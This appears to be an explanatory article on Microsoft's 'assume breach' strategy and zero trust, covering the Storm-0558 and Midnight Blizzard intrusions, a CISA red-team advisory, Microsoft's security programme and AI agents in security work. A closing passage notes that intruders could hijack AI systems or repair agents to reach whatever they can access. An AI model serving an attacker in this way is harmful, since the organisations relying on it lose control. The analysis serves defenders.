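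The NSA's examples closely resemble Microsoft's stolen developer login. If the thief uses their own laptop, the system does not recognise the device, refuses access and records the attempt. If the thief has taken over the developer's laptop, both the user and the device pass the check. The thief can then reach only what the developer's role allows, and monitoring may detect unusual behaviour. In this second case, zero trust limits the damage but does not prevent it, and it helps more when the organisation has kept the developer's access rights narrow.

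Later in 2021, Executive Order 14028 required US federal agencies to adopt zero trust. The Pentagon's strategy of October 2022 contains 152 activities, according to the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), which still lists "assume breach" as one of the main principles. Adoption on this scale is not evidence that the design works. NIST surveyed the available products for its 2020 publication and concluded that they were not mature enough for widespread use. Rose and colleagues also expected attackers to adapt, perhaps by tricking people into giving up their second authentication factor. The NSA worried that administrators would tire of refusing access by default and always assuming a breach.

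### Four meanings and one slogan

By 2022, people were using the phrase in at least four ways:

| Use | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's overall strategy | An attacker will get in or is already inside | Spend on detection, exercises and recovery as well as prevention |
| Design rule | An attacker may control any one account or machine | Limit what each can reach |
| Zero trust principle | Any request may come from an attacker | Check every request, including internal ones |
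| "Assumed breach" test | The testers have already got in | Measure how far they can go |

A company can check every request without ever holding a war game, or run excellent war games while still trusting everyone inside its network.

In an "assumed breach" test, the client gives the testers an ordinary employee's account or laptop and asks what they can reach from there. Because the testers do not spend weeks trying to get in, they have more time to look for routes through the network. The test shows how much damage one lost account could do, but not how hard that account would be to steal. Microsoft's red team usually has to find its own way in. In its current advice for designing cloud systems, though, Microsoft recommends something close to an assumed breach test. It tells teams to plan their tests as if someone had already attacked the system, and to use war games to check how well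 they can contain the damage.

Microsoft promoted the phrase "assume breach". Trade journalists picked it up from the 2014 paper, for example in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Issues New Advice on Defending Against Pass-the-Hash Attacks*, and O'Reilly's *Assume breach* teaches it as an approach to security in general. Microsoft's influence on other people's work is easiest to document for attack graphs. In 2016, three security specialists released BloodHound, a free tool that maps the routes through a Windows network. *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, by Robbins, one of the three, introduces the tool with Lambert's remark. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also opens the description of its Attack Flow project with the remark. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, a later paper on which links to cut, describes BloodHound as modelling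 the "identity snowball attack", a term that Dunagan and colleagues coined at Microsoft.

The evidence that Microsoft influenced zero trust is much weaker. Two of the NSA's three principles match Microsoft's word for word, which is unlikely to be chance, but this does not establish who borrowed from whom. The NSA's 2021 guidance cites four works, none by Microsoft, and the main reference list in NIST's publication contains no Microsoft source either. Officials do not always cite what influenced them, so Microsoft may still have helped spread the wording. The idea itself was already familiar at the NSA, where Debora Plunkett had publicly called in 2010 for systems built on the same assumption.

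## Two real intrusions into Microsoft and what followed (2023 to 2026)

In 2023 and early 2024, two foreign espionage groups read email inside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the first group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China. It calls the second Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The fullest account of the first intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists that investigated major incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully, and much of the account is based on what the company told the board.

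### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

When somebody logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make valid tokens for other people without knowing their passwords. Storm-0558 had such a key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021.

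Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had automated replacement only for its business customers' keys, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. A consumer key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes, but Microsoft had started to list both kinds of key in one place without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. Exchange Online, the mail service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The board concluded that Storm-0558 could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

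The group targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It read the mail of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Security staff at the State Department were the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June 2023. The next day, a detection rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" set off several alerts. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. The staff had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes, so the rule could flag anything unusual. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

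Only customers with a premium licence could see that log, and the board heard that few if any of the other victims had one. After telling the Commerce Department that it was a victim, Microsoft could turn on the log for future activity but could not supply records for the missing weeks. Microsoft has since made this logging available to more customers.

The board dates the first known access to 15 May, a month before anyone noticed. The intrusion may have begun earlier, but the standard logs went back only 30 days.

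Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it realised that somebody was forging tokens, and the next day it gave the incident its highest urgency rating. According to the board's timeline, which includes no explanation of the order, Microsoft had cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before it realised tokens were being forged. In any case, the key was useless within 11 days of the State Department's call. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that it had lost access.

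Microsoft could not explain how or when the group had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider was involved and that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Storm-0558 could have reached the dump through an engineer's account that it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft soon realised it had found no dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board's repeated questions.

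The 2021 intrusion did happen. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group used it to get into Microsoft's network. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group got the key this way.

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It thought any one of the failings might have been understandable on its own.

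The comparison with competitors is probably the most damaging part of the board's review. Investigators link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google then rebuilt its identity system so that it records every token it issues and can reject any it has no record of, as far as possible. It also automated key replacement where it could. Microsoft dates its assume breach strategy to the same year, yet 14 years later it accepted tokens it had never issued. The board spoke to all the major US cloud providers, but relied largely on the competitors' own descriptions of their systems.

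### Midnight Blizzard and the old test tenant

In the second intrusion, according to Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard used "password spraying", which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The group limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid setting off alarms, and sent its traffic through home internet connections to look like ordinary users. It guessed the password of an account without multifactor authentication in an old test tenant.

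From there the group took these steps:

1. It took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
2. It created more applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
3. It used the old test application to give its new applications a role that opens mailboxes across Exchange Online.
4. It logged in as those applications and collected mail.

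The group got in during November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024, at least six weeks later. By then the group had read the email of some of the company's senior leaders. Microsoft's investigators found evidence of the intrusion in records of how programs had accessed mailboxes, and their existing knowledge of the group's habits helped them.

On 8 March, Microsoft disclosed that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. Either the intruders had kept or regained some access after January, or Microsoft had needed weeks to determine the extent of the intrusion.

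The application's rights went against the spirit of Microsoft's rule that production systems should trust nothing in the test environment. The attack path from a forgotten account to the leaders' mail was very short, and removing the old application's rights would have cut it.

### How the defences performed

| | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A customer noticed after a month | Microsoft noticed after at least six weeks |
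| Response | Key cancelled within 11 days of the customer's call; theft unexplained | Investigation began at once; access to source code disclosed eight weeks later |
| Containment | One key could open almost any mailbox | One test account led to senior leaders' mail |

Detection was poor in both cases, although Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard itself. The responses were better. Containment was worst, and it is the part a company controls most fully before an attack begins.

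With a forged token, Storm-0558 reached its target almost immediately, so even a very fast blue team would have lost some mail. Microsoft's best chance to detect the intrusion came earlier, when somebody took the key, but it did not have the logs to see that happen. Midnight Blizzard had to complete several steps, each of which left a trace. Microsoft now advises customers to set an alert for the step in which an application gains the mailbox role.

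### Did the strategy fail, or did Microsoft not apply it?

The two intrusions could mean that assume breach failed. Microsoft had practised it for more than a decade, with full-time staff attacking and defending its systems, and two groups of intruders still read sensitive mail for weeks.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that Microsoft never applied it to the systems that mattered here. A company that expected to lose a signing key would replace its keys often, limit what each key could access and record every use. A company that expected intruders in its test systems would not give a test application access to corporate mail. Assume breach arguably did lead to the discovery of Storm-0558, but by a customer, the State Department. The department did roughly what the strategy recommends. It assumed that somebody might get at its mail, learned what normal access looked like and investigated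 a doubtful alert.

The second reading fits the facts better, but it hardly excuses Microsoft, whose written definition of "assume breach" covers all identities and all internal networks. A programme that misses whatever people have forgotten has a serious gap, because attackers look for forgotten things. This reading also risks making the strategy impossible to refute, if its supporters can blame every breach on not applying it enough.

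A third possibility is that the red team had already reported one or both weaknesses and managers did not act. The board's criticism of Microsoft's priorities would fit this, but there is no public evidence either way. If managers did ignore the red team, it needs more authority, rather than the wider remit it would need if it had missed the old key.

### Does assuming breach excuse weak prevention?

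In the Storm-0558 case, the board found that Microsoft lacked practices for prevention (secure key storage), containment (separate keys for each customer) and detection (checks for forged tokens). Replacing the old key on time would have stopped the attack, which seems to support the worry that a company that expects intruders may tolerate weak prevention. But if Microsoft had been neglecting prevention in favour of detection, it should at least have been good at detection.

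Nelson, who leads the red team, does not accept the excuse. He warned that red-team findings can come too late, and said on The BlueHat Podcast that it is "impossible to win in this game if you do not do design-time security". The other main causes of breaches he named were systems that nobody knows are exposed, badly kept credentials and excessive permissions. These causes fit the two intrusions rather well. He also said many breaches happen because people assume an attacker will not find something.

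On 25 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provided some outside evidence in *A Tale of Two SOCs*, advisory AA26-237A. The staff of an SOC, or security operations centre, do the work of a blue team. The advisory covers two organisations that CISA's red team had attacked at the same time with much the same methods. One provided government services and the other ran water systems.

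According to breached.company (2026), a security blog, the red team began at both organizations by taking over a web application that still had its default password. It then sent phishing emails from an internal address, which recipients tend to trust and filters tend to let through. The water operator's staff noticed when the malicious file ran. They took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). CISA had to abandon that route and restart with an assumed breach test.

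Nobody at the government organisation responded, and the red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. The monitoring tools had raised alerts, but thousands of false alerts buried them. The analysts also had to work across several separate tools and had limited authority to escalate what they found.

The water operator's pass was only partial, although *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) treated the results as a pass and a fail. CISA's red team eventually took full control of the Windows domain at both organisations and reached their sensitive systems, but the water operator caught some of the later activity too. A real attacker who lost the first foothold might have given up or tried again with a more convincing email.

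Two organisations are too few to establish why one did better, but the results count against relying on detection alone. The water operator's staff were about as fast as anyone could reasonably ask, but the attackers still took the domain once they had a foothold. The government organisation also had a cloud application with permission to read every user's mail, the kind of access Midnight Blizzard had used against Microsoft more than two years earlier.

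### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, on 2 November 2023, the same month that Midnight Blizzard got in. By April 2025 it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the programme, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported that Microsoft had moved signing keys into hardware security modules, which are built to keep keys from leaving them, and into specially protected virtual machines. Of Microsoft's changes, this one responds most directly to the Storm-0558 intrusion.

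The latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| User and device pairs with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication | 99.97% |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Resources that no longer allow public access | More than 732,000 |
| Isolation of credentials across internal boundaries | 98.7% |
| New detections | More than 100 this year, over 350 in total |

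The first two rows address the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used. They also show that 1.4 million unused applications had piled up, any of which an intruder might have tried to take over. Percentages close to 100 can still leave many gaps. In a company with a million user and device pairs, 0.03% would be 300 pairs, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. The percentages also cover only the accounts that the company knows about, so Microsoft's advice to list and classify every tenant may matter more than any figure in the table.

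Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having met their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so if it still has 28, the other ten are further behind.

Outside opinions of Microsoft's security work vary. Rob Joyce, a member of the review board and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old systems and improve basic security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* accepts that the company seems sincere but rejects its claim to the largest such effort in history, on the grounds that Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had for a security drive 22 years earlier. The board had recommended that Microsoft consider putting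 new features second until security had improved substantially.

The programme seems to have given Microsoft's security staff more authority over its engineering teams. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in June 2025, Nelson called the adoption of assume breach the red team's first big moment, and the two intrusions "really big inflection points" that changed how Microsoft governs security. The intrusions are also part of the reason the red team now mainly imitates state-backed attackers. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft's threat intelligence group, said security staff now give engineering teams lists of things they must do, which she had not seen at Microsoft before. Both speakers work for Microsoft, but DeGrippo's remark supports the board's view of the earlier culture.

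All these figures measure work done, so customers cannot tell from them whether the blue team now catches the red team sooner. Microsoft still does not appear to have published any series of exercise results.

### AI in the red team's work

In 2024, Nelson described his plans for AI systems that would use attack graphs. He expected them to handle known patterns and leave new kinds of attack to people. A year later he was more concerned about what AI could find. He said attackers could use it to search public and stolen source code for subtle flaws, so the red team had to do the same. He also expected attackers to describe an attack in words and have AI write the code.

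Nelson also treats AI systems as targets. Companies connect them to internal documents to keep their answers up to date, and increasingly let them start automated tasks. An intruder who takes control of such a system may gain access to everything it can reach, so the system is a new point on the attack graph.

By July 2026, Microsoft had built a system of several AI agents that examines a cloud service's source code, permissions, network layout and running state together. It looks for flaws that are dangerous only in combination, such as a minor coding error in a program that has too many rights. The path from the old test tenant to corporate mail was one such combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. This low rate of false alarms matters given what happened at CISA's government organisation, but it does not show how many flaws the system missed.

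Microsoft is also selling this approach as a product. Its *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) introduced Project Perception, which entered public preview on 3 August. In a continuous loop, red agents look for ways to break in, blue agents investigate and determine which risks matter, and green agents make repairs. This division of work closely follows that of Microsoft's human teams. Google had announced similar red, blue and green agents in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

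Agents that run continuously could test far more of a company's systems than people can, including old, dull ones that a human red team might skip, provided someone has connected them to the product. Microsoft says humans stay in control. But an agent that can repair settings across a whole company needs broad rights, so a customer who assumes breach would also have to plan for an attacker taking over the agent.
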